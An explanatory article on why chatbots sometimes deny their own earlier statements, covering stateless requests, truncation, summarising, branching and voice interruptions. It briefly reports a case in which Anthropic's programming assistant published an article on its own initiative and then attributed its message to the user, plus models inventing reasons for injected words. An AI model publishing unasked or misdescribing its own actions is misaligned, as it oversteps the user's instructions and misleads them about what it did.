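# Mechanical causes of chatbots appearing to deny their own earlier statements

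## How a chatbot has access to what it said before

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots sometimes mistakenly deny an earlier statement that the user can still read on the screen.

For example, a camera shop's chatbot says in its third answer, "You have 30 days to return the camera". The customer then asks about lenses, memory cards and delivery times. When the customer brings up the return again, the chatbot says in its fortieth answer, "I never said 30 days". When the customer scrolls up, the earlier sentence is still there.

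If a human shop assistant denied an earlier statement, it would look like forgetfulness or a lie. When a chatbot does it, some users call it gaslighting, which roughly means trying to make someone doubt their own memory, but the word may not fit a program that may have no motive. The denial can also have a mechanical cause, which is a feature or fault of the system around the model, or an effect of chance in how the system picks words, that produces a denial without any learned tendency to evade. Whether such causes are plausible depends on what the model has to work from when it produces its fortieth answer, which is often less than the customer assumes.

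### No record between replies

When the model finishes an answer, it retains nothing of the conversation. Training fixed its internal numbers before the conversation began, and chatting does not change them. The third answer can influence the fortieth only if the software around the model sends the third answer again, as text, along with the new question.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", which means that nothing carries over from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to building on the company's Claude models, says that developers must by default send the full conversation history every time. *Keeping track of information*, a University of Cambridge course page, teaches the same thing. Developers can easily check this, because a chatbot cannot repeat the user's previous question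 if they leave the history out.

Both companies also offer storage that can look like memory. OpenAI can keep a conversation on its servers, so a developer can refer to it instead of resending it. Anthropic has a trial feature called message threads that works similarly, although a thread expires five minutes after its last request. In both cases, the service stores the record and feeds it back to the model. One sign of this is that OpenAI charges for all the earlier input in a stored conversation each time the developer adds to it.

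### How the software builds one request

Suppose the customer now types "You told me 30 days, so can I still send it back?" A turn is one message by the user or one reply by the chatbot. The 39 earlier questions and their 39 answers make 78 turns, so this message is the 79th.

The software usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and the customer normally does not see. The shop's prompt might set a polite tone and state the current return policy. These instructions can change between replies. OpenAI's *Text generation* states that one type of instruction applies only to the current request, even when the service stores the rest of the conversation. So the shop could shorten its return period to 14 days between the third answer and the fortieth, and the model would then receive the new policy and, at best, its own old answer.

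The earlier messages, or some of them, come next. Their length is measured in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one reply, counting both the input and the answer. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to add up the tokens in the selected history, the new question and the instructions, and to prune the history if the total is too close to the limit.

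The limit is large compared with the camera conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's newest models, and even the older limit of 200,000 is about 500 pages by Anthropic's estimate. If a question and its answer take 200 tokens together, forty such exchanges take 8,000. A full context window is therefore a poor explanation for this denial, unless the shop's software also loads long manuals or product lists into each request.

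But a developer can send less than the context window allows, for example to save money. Because every request repeats the history, the input over forty answers adds up to roughly 160,000 tokens, about twenty times the length of the conversation. Sending only the latest ten exchanges avoids most of that expense, but it also leaves out the third answer.

The software then combines the selected messages into a single sequence. *Chat templates* describes this step in a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the tools to run them. Each message has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", and a template joins the messages with special markers that show where each role's text begins. A final marker opens the assistant's turn. Without it, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The resulting text (the instructions, any earlier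 messages the software included, and the new message) is the context.

The model continues this text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software chooses one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the chosen token added to the end. This random choice is sampling. If *c* is the context and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

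$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The earlier conversation enters this formula only through *c*. If the software left out the third answer and no other message in *c* repeats or reflects it, the probability of "I never said 30 days" is the same as if the third answer had said 14 days, so a denial would be a guess about missing text. Even when *c* contains the third answer, the reply may be an acknowledgement on one run and a denial on another, because the formula gives probabilities rather than a fixed reply. *An AI Odyssey Part 2 Prompting Peril* (2026) points out that identical inputs do not guarantee identical outputs in practice, even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero.

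### What the customer sees

Once the reply is complete, the software displays it and usually stores it for the next request. The visible transcript is the conversation as it appears on the customer's screen. It can differ from what the model receives, although the two often match closely and are easily confused.

Users can sometimes see messages on screen that are no longer in the model's context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* says that the company's apps can summarise earlier messages as the window fills while keeping the full chat history. Developers may see no change either, because Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that edits the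 context on the company's servers while the developer's program keeps the unedited history. Some interfaces do show the difference, such as the chat tool described in Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction*, which greys out the messages it has folded into a summary and lets the user open and correct that summary.

Notices shown by the interface may never reach the model either. Language Log's *Conversational common ground* (2026) describes a question about "Fable" that the writer typed directly beneath an on-screen notice that Anthropic's model Fable 5 was unavailable. Claude's answer put a video game called Fable first. A commenter suspected that Claude had never received the notice, but was inferring this from the reply and did not have the request sent to Claude.

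The context can also contain text the customer never saw, usually a system prompt, and "assistant" messages the model did not write. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers write earlier assistant messages themselves and send them as part of the history. For example, the shop's software might insert a stock reply about returns whenever a customer mentions them. The reply would look like any other answer on the screen, and in the context it would have the same "assistant" label as text the model produced.

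### Recognising its own text

A model has slightly more to go on than that label. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models respond to the same 20 prompts, then ran each model over all the responses and measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Every model had lower entropy on its own responses than on any other model's. A version of Llama-3.1-70B without the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant showed no such gap on the same text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters (the internal numbers set by training) and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats, a unit of entropy, in models with about 70 billion.

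This is recognition in a weak sense, a statistical difference in how the model processes the text. An experiment in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a chatbot saying "that was not me". Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". On the next turn, he asked whether the word was intended or an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

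He then repeated the test after adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the sentence before the forced reply. The model called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect. The answer to "did you mean to say that?" therefore depended partly on what the model had computed before the word appeared, not only on the label. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two most capable models in the study. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and that the intervention is artificial.

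Both findings qualify the claim that a model keeps no record, but neither means that the model remembers the third answer. The clues come from text in the current context and from what the model computes as it processes that text. If the software left "You have 30 days" out of the context, the model has nothing to recognise.

### Contradiction, denial and disowning

Users tend to describe three different behaviours in the same words. One is contradiction. If the fortieth answer had been "You have 14 days to return the camera", with no mention of the earlier figure, the chatbot would have contradicted itself about the return policy without making any claim about the conversation.

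*RankJudge* and *PICon*, which both deal with consistency across several turns, differ on how strictly to define contradiction. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations to test automated graders, includes subtle shifts such as "primary factor" becoming "one of several factors". *PICon* (2026), which questions chatbots playing a character, tells its grader to choose a reading without conflict whenever possible. "You have 30 days if the box is unopened" might count as a contradiction under *RankJudge*'s broader definition, while *PICon*'s grader could accept it as a detail the chatbot had left out, even though that detail matters a good deal to a customer who has opened the box.

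The denial "I never said 30 days" is a claim about the conversation, so the visible transcript can show it to be false whatever the shop's policy is. A chatbot can also deny making a statement without contradicting it. For example, it could deny having mentioned 30 days and then correctly say that the period is 30 days.

A chatbot disowns a statement when it accepts that the words exist but denies having written them. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, reports an example from Anthropic's programming assistant. He had asked for a preview of an article and a list of its five worst errors. The assistant found five, then wrote a message that called them intentional and asked for the article to go live, and published the article. When Dwyer asked about this, the assistant replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

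In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), he argued that the surrounding software had probably labelled the assistant's own text as the user's. If so, the reply misdescribed what happened but matched the labels in the context. Readers then told him of similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, which made it seem less likely that a fault in one program was the whole explanation. A chatbot's denial can also be true. For example, if the 30-day sentence was the shop's stock reply, the model did not write it.

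### Three questions about a denial

In the camera example, checking whether the statement was in the context means finding out what the shop's software sent when it requested the fortieth answer. If the third answer was missing, the model had no access to the sentence and could not have been concealing it. But that doesn't explain why the model didn't reply "I can't see that part of our conversation", which would have been more accurate.

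An earlier statement can be in the context without influencing the reply. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows. Sampling can also produce a bad reply from a context that usually produces a good one.

If the model could use the statement, someone may still have trained or instructed it not to acknowledge it. The shop's system prompt might forbid the chatbot from confirming any return period. Or the cause might be trained evasiveness, where the model has learned to avoid acknowledging certain statements even when they are in the context.

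The evidence on these questions comes from product documentation, proofs and experiments, observation of services in use, and cases that users have published. No one kind of evidence is enough to explain a single case. Documentation can show that the shop's software was able to drop the third answer, and an experiment can show how often a model overlooks such a sentence, but neither shows what happened in this customer's chat. The customer's screenshot proves that the chatbot denied its earlier statement, but it doesn't include the context that produced the denial.

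## Long conversations in which earlier messages are cut, summarised or overlooked

Every request has to fit inside the context window, but a conversation keeps growing. To make room, the software around the model can leave out the oldest messages, replace them with a summary, or clear bulky material such as old search results. Any of these can remove "You have 30 days to return the camera" from the context while the sentence stays on the customer's screen. Even if the sentence remains in the context, it may have no effect on the answer.

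### Leaving out the oldest messages

Truncation means leaving out earlier messages so that the rest fit in the context window. Anthropic notes in its developer documentation that chat interfaces such as its own claude.ai can manage the window on a rolling "first in, first out" basis. The oldest messages are dropped first, and more are dropped each time the conversation outgrows the window.

A developer who calls the model directly gets different behaviour. Anthropic's API, which programs use to send requests to its models, rejects an input larger than the context window and returns the error "prompt is too long", so the model writes no reply. With Claude 4.5 and newer models, the API accepts an input that fits but leaves too little room for a full reply. The reply then stops when it reaches the limit, but the earlier messages remain intact.

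By default, the API doesn't choose which messages to drop, so the developer has to. A chat app has code that chooses before it sends the request. The shortened request is valid, so the model answers it normally and there is no error to display. The app shows a notice only if its designers have added one.

The model may not be able to tell that earlier messages were cut, because a conversation missing its first seven exchanges can look just like one that began at the eighth. This may partly explain why a chatbot says "I never said that" when "I can't see that part of our conversation" would be more accurate.

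Some arithmetic shows when the camera shop's promise would disappear. Suppose the context window is 32,000 tokens, the shop's instructions take 2,000, and the software sets aside 4,000 for the new question and the reply. That leaves 26,000 tokens for earlier messages. If each exchange takes 800 tokens, the number of earlier exchanges that fit is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{32{,}000-2{,}000-4{,}000}{800}\right\rfloor=\lfloor 32.5\rfloor=32.$$

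The model has room for 32 earlier exchanges. At exchange 40 there are 39, so it no longer has the oldest 7, including the third answer, which contained the 30-day promise. That answer dropped out at exchange 36, when there were 35 earlier exchanges. If the customer had asked about the return at exchange 35, the model would still have had the promise.

The number of missing exchanges depends heavily on message length. If each exchange were 200 tokens, 130 would fit and none would be missing at exchange 40. But if the customer pastes 10,000 tokens of a camera manual into the newest message, on top of the 4,000 already set aside, only 20 of the longer exchanges fit and 19 are missing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* tells users that a few long exchanges can take up more room than many short ones, so no fixed number of messages fills a chat.

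When the customer types "You told me 30 days", the number returns to the context only as the customer's claim. The model has nothing to check it against unless a later answer repeated the number.

### The windows in chat apps

A window of 32,000 tokens is small for a current model but not for a chat app, because the company that runs the app can set a lower limit than the model allows. The limit often depends on what the user pays. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a total window of 27,000 tokens for ChatGPT's quick "instant" answers on the free plan.

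AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* reports what OpenAI's tables showed for the paid plans on September 9, 2026. AI Toolbox sells a ChatGPT add-on, so it is not a neutral source, but its figure for the free plan matches OpenAI's. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accepts 1.05 million tokens through the API but only 256,000 in the app on the Plus plan. Some models have a similar gap in Claude's apps. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts a million tokens through the API, but Anthropic gives paying users a 500,000-token window when they chat with it in the apps.

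The table repeats the calculation from the camera example for these windows. The calculation again assumes 800 tokens for each exchange and 6,000 for everything except earlier messages. It also assumes that the app drops the oldest messages first.

| App and plan | Window (tokens) | Earlier exchanges that fit | Third answer drops out at exchange |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT Free, instant | 27,000 | 26 | 30 |
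| ChatGPT Go, Plus and Business, instant | 54,000 | 60 | 64 |
| ChatGPT Pro and Enterprise, instant | 128,000 | 152 | 156 |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus, Business and Enterprise, reasoning | 256,000 | 312 | 316 |
| ChatGPT Pro, reasoning | 400,000 | 492 | 496 |
| Claude paid plans, older models | 200,000 | 242 | 246 |
| Claude paid plans, several 2026 models including Opus 4.8 | 500,000 | 617 | 621 |
| Claude paid plans, newest models | 1,000,000 | 1,242 | 1,246 |

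On these assumptions, only the free ChatGPT plan would have lost the promise by exchange 40. The figures vary by model and date. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* gives 196,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Thinking, while AI Toolbox lists 256,000 for reasoning on the Enterprise plan.

A conversation may also reach the limit sooner than the table suggests. OpenAI estimates that a free user can enter about 12 pages of text, whereas 27,000 tokens would be about 67 pages at Anthropic's rate of 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. This is partly because the window also has to hold the system's instructions, any stored memories, and the model's own working and reply. OpenAI warns that the space for user input can change with the features in use, so the same conversation might lose its third answer earlier on one day than on another.

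### Replacing messages with a summary

Compaction replaces old messages with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the version that the company offers to developers. When the input passes a threshold, the model writes a summary and continues from there. The threshold is 150,000 tokens by default, and developers can't set it below 50,000. On later requests, the service drops every message that came before the summary.

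The amount a summary shortens a conversation varies. In Anthropic's example for a related tool that runs in the developer's own program, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens becomes a summary of 2,000 to 3,000, a reduction of around 97%. Most of the lost text may not be needed, but the model has to predict which details someone will ask about later.

Suppose the summary of the camera conversation includes the line "The customer asked about returns, and the assistant discussed the return policy", but omits the number of days. When the customer says "You told me 30 days", the model has a record that returns came up but no figure, so it might answer, "We discussed the return policy, but I never gave you a specific number of days." That denial is more convincing than one caused by truncation because the chatbot correctly recalls the topic. If the shop's instructions now give a 14-day period, the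 model might instead assume that it said 14 days earlier.

A summary can introduce errors, for instance by recording the promise as "about a month". Later summaries are based on earlier ones, so a detail lost in the first is unlikely to return. Anthropic's apps may be an exception, because the company says Claude can still refer to the full chat history after summarising. This suggests that the model has some way to look back, but it may not always do so before answering.

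The instructions for writing the summary affect which details it keeps. Anthropic's default request for the automatic service asks for anything helpful in continuing the task, including its state and next steps, and doesn't mention exact wording. The default request in the developer-side tool is longer and includes "Any promises made to the user". A model following it would have more reason to keep the 30 days. Developers can replace either request, and in the developer-side tool they can have a cheaper model write the summary. Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early details among the less suitable uses of that tool, and a dispute over what a shop promised in its third answer would need that kind of recall.

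In some systems, people can't easily inspect the summary. When OpenAI's service compacts a conversation, it returns an encrypted item to the developer, who can tell that compaction took place but can't read what it kept. Dartmouth's summaries are editable, so a customer could add the missing number.

The forty exchanges in the example total only 32,000 tokens. Anthropic's lowest threshold for summarising is 50,000, so they would not trigger a summary unless the shop's software also loaded long documents. Reaching the default threshold would take more than 180 exchanges. A developer who writes separate summarising code can run it at any conversation length.

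Compaction is still often better than truncation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two ways of running GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games. The benchmark's software discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, and discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model scored 13.3% with this setup, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction.

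OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from truncation. The company also has an interest in recommending its own settings. A summary that helps a model play a game may still lose the exact words of a promise, because the model needs to remember how the game works rather than how it described the game earlier.

### Clearing old tool results

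Many chatbots can use tools, such as a web search or a lookup in a company database. The software puts the result into the context as text, and a single result can be much longer than the conversation around it. Anthropic lets developers clear old results automatically. By default, clearing starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens, removes the oldest results first and keeps the three most recent uses of a tool. (A related setting clears old reasoning traces.)

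Clearing tool results causes less trouble for the camera customer than truncation would, because the chatbot's own messages stay in place. If the shop's chatbot looked up the returns page and then wrote "You have 30 days", that sentence remains and only the page is removed. The chatbot is then more likely to withdraw the statement because it can no longer support it than to deny having made it. But if it wrote "Yes, your camera is covered by the period on that page", the number of days was only in the tool result. After clearing, the model can see that it agreed, but not what period it agreed to.

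The service leaves a placeholder where each removed result was, which gives the model a reason to look the page up again or reply that the result is missing. Developers can also exempt a particular tool's results from removal, so the shop could preserve all results retrieved from its returns page.

Clearing can improve results on the tasks Anthropic recommends it for. In Anthropic's internal tests, context editing, which includes this clearing, improved performance on complex search tasks by 29%. In a separate 100-turn web search test, it cut token use by 84% and let the model finish work that would otherwise have exceeded its context limit. Neither test measured whether a chatbot could later account for what it had said.

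### Which products tell the user

In a long conversation, users of Claude's apps may see that Claude is "organizing its thoughts", which Anthropic explains as automatic summarising. The message doesn't show which details the summary left out. The feature requires code execution, a setting that lets Claude run programs. Even with it on, conversations can occasionally hit the length limit, according to Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits*.

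ChatGPT can show a notice that the context window is full, and it may offer to start a new chat with a summary. OpenAI warns that this summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of something the user wrote. The user can still read the old chat, so if they continue in the new one, they may see ChatGPT deny a promise it made in the old one.

What ChatGPT does before that notice appears is less clear. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* describes truncation, while its July 2026 article says that ChatGPT summarises a conversation that grows too long and then continues. AI Toolbox claims that the app usually drops the earliest messages silently and never warns users as a chat fills up, but it sells an extension that shows how full the window is, so it benefits if people believe this. Digital Today, relaying another outlet's account, also reports that ChatGPT may gradually stop using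 the early parts of a chat as it nears the limit.

These accounts may describe different plans or dates. OpenAI's is the most direct account of the newer system, but it appears in an article about a puzzle benchmark and doesn't cover each plan separately. In *Add a Conversation Capacity Gauge and Custom Warning Threshold*, a user on OpenAI's forum asked for a warning such as "This chat is 80% full". That fits the claim that ChatGPT had no gauge showing how full a chat was, but one request is weak evidence.

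The most explicit notice appears to come from Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Users in the forum thread *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation* quote a message saying that the server had cleared the start of the conversation because it "grew too large". Users can therefore see what happened and roughly where the gap is. However, one user saw the message during the first prompt and complained that the tool then mixed up several conversations, so the cause in that case may have been a bug rather than a full context window.

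Developers can get better records of these cuts than users can. When Anthropic's service clears tool results, its response to the developer includes the number of results and tokens removed. The camera shop could therefore have a record of exactly how much was cut, even if its customer saw nothing.

### Text the model has but does not use

A model may overlook an earlier answer even when it is still in the context. Models lose accuracy and recall in long inputs, which developers call context rot, and this can begin well before the context window is full. The problem matters more as windows grow, because a million-token window makes truncation rarer but lets far more text accumulate around the sentence someone asks about.

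Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested this at Chroma, which makes databases for AI applications. In *Context Rot*, they gave 18 models questions about long chat histories. One version of each prompt contained the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and the other contained only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Both versions contained the evidence needed for the answer, but the models did clearly better on the short one. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they tended not to answer when the long history seemed ambiguous.

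They also hid a single sentence in a long text and asked the models about it. As the text got longer, performance fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. It fell further when the text contained similar sentences that didn't answer the question. In those cases, the Claude models more often responded that they couldn't find an answer, and OpenAI's GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

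In the camera conversation, "You told me 30 days" is close to the original sentence, which should make that sentence easier to find. A new 14-day policy in the shop's instructions would make it harder to find, because the model could pick up that similar sentence instead. The conversation is much shorter than Chroma's histories, so length alone is a weak explanation for overlooking the promise.

The position of a sentence can also matter. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* mentions a 2023 Stanford paper in which models were poor at remembering facts from the middle. It also reports that Anthropic's researchers found in May 2026 that even leading models missed a "subtly dangerous action" up to 30 times more often when it came toward the end of a long interaction. The second result shows that newer models still have the problem. But "up to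 30 times" is the worst case, and without a starting rate it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 3% or from 3% to 90%. Neither result shows that models are most likely to miss things early in a conversation, where the 30-day promise was.

Models can also struggle in short conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as programming and mathematics into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. Although the conversations fit easily in every model's context window, average performance across 15 models and six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, performance stayed close to the original, so the splitting itself had done little harm.

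The researchers ran each task repeatedly and measured a model's best results separately from the spread between its good and bad runs. The best results fell by about 15%, while the spread more than doubled. Much of this happened because models guessed at missing details, answered too early and then relied too heavily on that answer, which is almost the opposite of denying an earlier statement. On a summarising task, though, the models used less material from the middle turns than from the first and last, which is closer to the camera case.

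Both 2025 studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their exact numbers may not hold for a chatbot in use today. Neither study measured how often a model replied "I never said that" when a user correctly said "You told me 30 days". A model that overlooks the promise might give the wrong period, admit that it can't find the statement or deny having made it, and all three can count as failures in a recall score. If a model missed the sentence in 10 of 100 runs and denied it in 2 of those 10, the recall test would give a 10% failure rate without showing the 2% denial rate.

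The customer's message also differs from a test question because it contains the answer. This could help the model find the earlier sentence or lead it to agree without checking it. Either way, denials would be rarer than expected from the recall scores.

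## Regenerated answers, edited messages and branches

Even in a short chat, a user may have read an answer that the model never receives. Most chat apps let users regenerate an answer or edit an earlier message. Either action starts a new version of the conversation, and the model then receives only that version.

### One conversation, several paths

Suppose the camera customer's third question is "How long do I have to return the camera?" and the chatbot gives answer A, "You have 30 days". The customer clicks the retry button and gets answer B, "You have 14 days". Random sampling alone can produce this difference. The customer continues from B and asks in the fortieth message, "You told me 30 days, so can I still send it back?"

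Chat software often stores a conversation like this as a tree. Every message after the first has one parent, which is the message it follows. Answers A and B have the same parent, the third question, so the tree divides there into two branches. To build the context, the software starts at the newest message and follows the parents back to the beginning. If *v* is the newest message and *p*(*m*) is the parent of message *m*, the path is

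$$\dots,\;p(p(v)),\;p(v),\;v.$$

This path includes answer B but not answer A, so the model receives at most 79 of the tree's 80 messages. "I never said 30 days" is correct for the conversation the model was given, although the customer did read the 30-day statement and may have a screenshot of it.

Scholarly's *Retrying with a Different Model*, a help page for a small chat product, states that the model gets whichever version of an answer the user has selected as context for later messages. If the customer switched back to A and asked about the return, that context would include the 30 days but not B or anything that followed it.

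### What each action removes

Retrying an answer removes it and everything after it from the context. If a user retries the third answer after forty complete exchanges, the new version follows just five messages, and the other 75 stay on the old branch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* says that users can retry any response and edit any of their own messages, so one click can remove most of a conversation from the context.

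Editing the third question also removes its original wording. Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat* says that the messages after the original stay on the earlier branch and that "Nothing is deleted". *Chat Thread*, from the documentation for another chat app, TypingMind, describes the same arrangement for both edits and retries.

Users don't always realise that they have created a branch. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wthrhonda211 reports losing more than 300 messages from a long chat after editing an early prompt, though the chat's search function still found them. A reply explained that the edit had started a new path and that a small counter near the message should lead back to the old one. If the user had continued from the edited prompt and asked about one of the missing answers, ChatGPT would have had no copy of it in that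 path.

The separation may not be perfect. The same user found that saved memories based on the missing messages still existed, so a memory feature could bring some of their content back. Someone else in the thread thought that replies in a third branch drew on material from the second, but gave no example that would show whether the cause was a memory or a bug.

How much a user can remove has also changed. In *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, users complain that an update let them edit only their latest message. *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* reports that retries of older answers also stopped working. While those limits applied, an edit or retry couldn't have removed a promise made many exchanges earlier.

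ChatGPT also has a "Branch in new chat" command, which copies the history up to a chosen point and leaves the original chat intact, as Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) explains. If the customer branches after the second answer and then gets the 30-day promise in the original chat, the new chat won't contain it. A branch is easier to notice than an edit because both chats appear in the list. In BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match*, the new chat had a title starting with "Branch" and a line across the page where it split off.

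Some chatbots occasionally show two answers side by side and ask the user to pick one. The customer reads both, perhaps one that says "30 days" and another that says "14 days", and picks the second because it is friendlier. If the product handles this choice as Scholarly handles versions, the "30 days" answer is removed from the context. The customer could easily remember both figures later but not which answer each came from, especially since they never pressed a retry button.

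The effect of stopping an answer midway is less predictable. Suppose the customer presses Stop after reading "You have 30 days", just before the chatbot adds "if the box is unopened". The software might save only the words that reached the screen, or it might discard the whole answer, in which case the model could later deny having mentioned 30 days. It might also save text that arrived after the customer pressed Stop. The model could then claim to have mentioned the unopened box, though that condition isn't on the customer's screen. OpenAI's help page on edits and retries doesn't say which of these ChatGPT does.

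### Interrupted voice replies

Documentation is much more precise about voice chats. A model can produce speech faster than a phone or computer plays it, so when the customer interrupts, the app may already have several sentences that the customer hasn't heard. If those sentences stayed in the context, the model would continue as though the customer had heard them.

In OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building voice apps, a conversation is a series of items that include the model's replies, according to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*. When the user interrupts, the app sends a `conversation.item.truncate` event with the time in milliseconds at which playback stopped. The service cuts the audio at that point and deletes its text transcript of the reply. The deletion is meant to keep text the user hasn't heard out of the context, according to *Class ConversationItemTruncateEvent* in the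 documentation for OpenAI's Java library. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* says that the company's software kit for voice apps cuts the audio automatically on one type of connection.

Suppose the full reply is "You have 30 days, or 14 if you have opened the box", and the customer interrupts after "30 days". If the cut is accurate, the model no longer has the second half and can correctly deny having mentioned 14 days. If the app reports a time one second too early, the cut may also remove "30 days", and the model may deny something the customer heard. If the reported time is too late, the model may claim to have explained the rule for opened boxes, which the customer never heard.

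Developers testing the service reported the last kind of error in the forum thread *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*. One interrupted long replies in OpenAI's demonstration app and found that the transcript often kept 5 to 10 seconds of speech that had never played. Another asked the model to count to 50, interrupted it at 5, and then asked how far it had got. The model gave a number in the 20s or 30s.

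One participant objected that the model works from the stored audio, not the transcript, so the transcript could be wrong even if the context was right. The first developer answered with a test in which the model had to give three facts and carry on if interrupted. The developer interrupted before hearing the first fact, and the model went straight to the third. The transcript contained the first two, which is fairly good evidence that the unheard speech had stayed in the context.

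These tests were informal, and at least one used a GPT-4o voice model. OpenAI has since released newer voice models. The first developer said the problem had lessened a few weeks after the original post, though later posters could still reproduce it. The tests don't show how often this happens in current voice apps, but they show that a documented procedure for matching the context to what the user heard can fail.

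The app's own records can be wrong in the same way. A developer connecting the service to phone calls notes in *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation* that transcript text keeps arriving even for audio the app later cuts. If the app logs this text as it arrives, the log could show that the caller was told about the 14 days even though they never heard that part.

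Google's Gemini also sends speech ahead of playback. In *Livekit interrupt logic*, a developer compared the audio Gemini had sent with the call's audio and found that the sentence continued well past the word where the call went silent. This shows that the app received the unheard words, but not whether Gemini kept them in its context.

### Answers withdrawn after the user has read them

Some chat services run a filter over an answer while it appears or just afterwards. If the filter flags the answer, the service replaces it with a notice. The user may have read most of the answer by then, so "You just told me that" can be accurate even though the text is no longer on the screen.

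What the model receives next depends on what the software does with its stored copy of the answer. If the filter only hides the answer on the screen, the next request can still contain it. In that case, a denial needs another explanation, such as an instruction not to discuss the subject. If the software replaces the stored answer with the notice, the model receives the notice as its own earlier reply and has no record of the original. The software could also drop the whole exchange, including the user's question.

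The screen looks much the same in all of these cases, and *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* doesn't cover withdrawn answers. A developer or operator could check whether the model still has the answer by looking at the next request. Without that check, an answer disappearing from the screen is weak evidence that the model has lost it too.

### A plugin that hid messages from the user but not from the model

The model's context can also include messages that the user no longer sees on the screen. This happened with MxChat, a WordPress plugin that adds a chatbot to a website. When a site owner turned off the plugin's chat persistence setting, visitors no longer saw their earlier conversations, but the software still sent those messages to the model.

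samymsa noticed this in the plugin's code. The function that fetched history for the model appeared to ignore the starting time that the display used to hide old messages. The plugin's support representative, m4xw3ll, confirmed that it did and said it was by design. The chatbot kept the history of the whole 24-hour session so that it could follow a visitor from page to page, while the empty chat box looked cleaner.

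A customer of the camera shop might read "You have 30 days" in the morning and come back in the afternoon to an empty chat. If the chatbot then said "As I mentioned, you have 30 days", it would be right about the stored conversation, but it would seem to be making this up because the customer could not see the earlier message. Or it might say "14 days" and, when asked whether it had ever said anything else, mention an earlier answer that the customer could no longer check.

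samymsa argued that the history on the screen should always match the history sent to the model, whichever period the plugin used, because users can't make sense of a reaction to messages they can't see. The representative agreed to align the two and released the change in version 3.0.6. The evidence here is better than in most user reports, since it comes from someone who read the code and from a representative who confirmed how it worked. It doesn't show how often the mismatch confused a visitor.

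### When the other version is hard to find

A version counter, such as "1/2", lets users see that they are on a different branch. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot chat* (2025) describes a control for switching between versions and comparing them. If the camera customer could switch from B back to A, that would probably settle the disagreement over 30 days.

In ChatGPT, this control hasn't been reliable. According to a reply to j_dub in *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, it appeared in browsers and the desktop app but not in the mobile app. Without it, an edit seems to replace the original message. The thread *Urgent regression* (2026) describes a more general failure in August 2026, when the arrows for switching versions disappeared after users reloaded a chat. In one conversation, the arrows remained through several reloads, then all disappeared after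 a later one.

One user in that thread was far into an alternative version of a chat when ChatGPT switched them to a different one, with no way to leave it. A customer who had been reading branch A would then see only branch B, which could make the chatbot's false denial of a statement in A especially convincing. The users didn't test what the model received after such a switch, so the context may not have changed along with the display.

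The old versions still existed, at least for users who recovered them. Some brought the arrows back by adding "?message" to the chat's web address, and others by opening the chat through an image in their library. OpenAI later replaced the arrows with a version history, according to a user in *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, who says that opening an older version now means creating a new chat and that temporary chats have lost the feature. The help pages have changed too, and the newer *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* has no section on edits, retries or branches.

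### What an exported chat records

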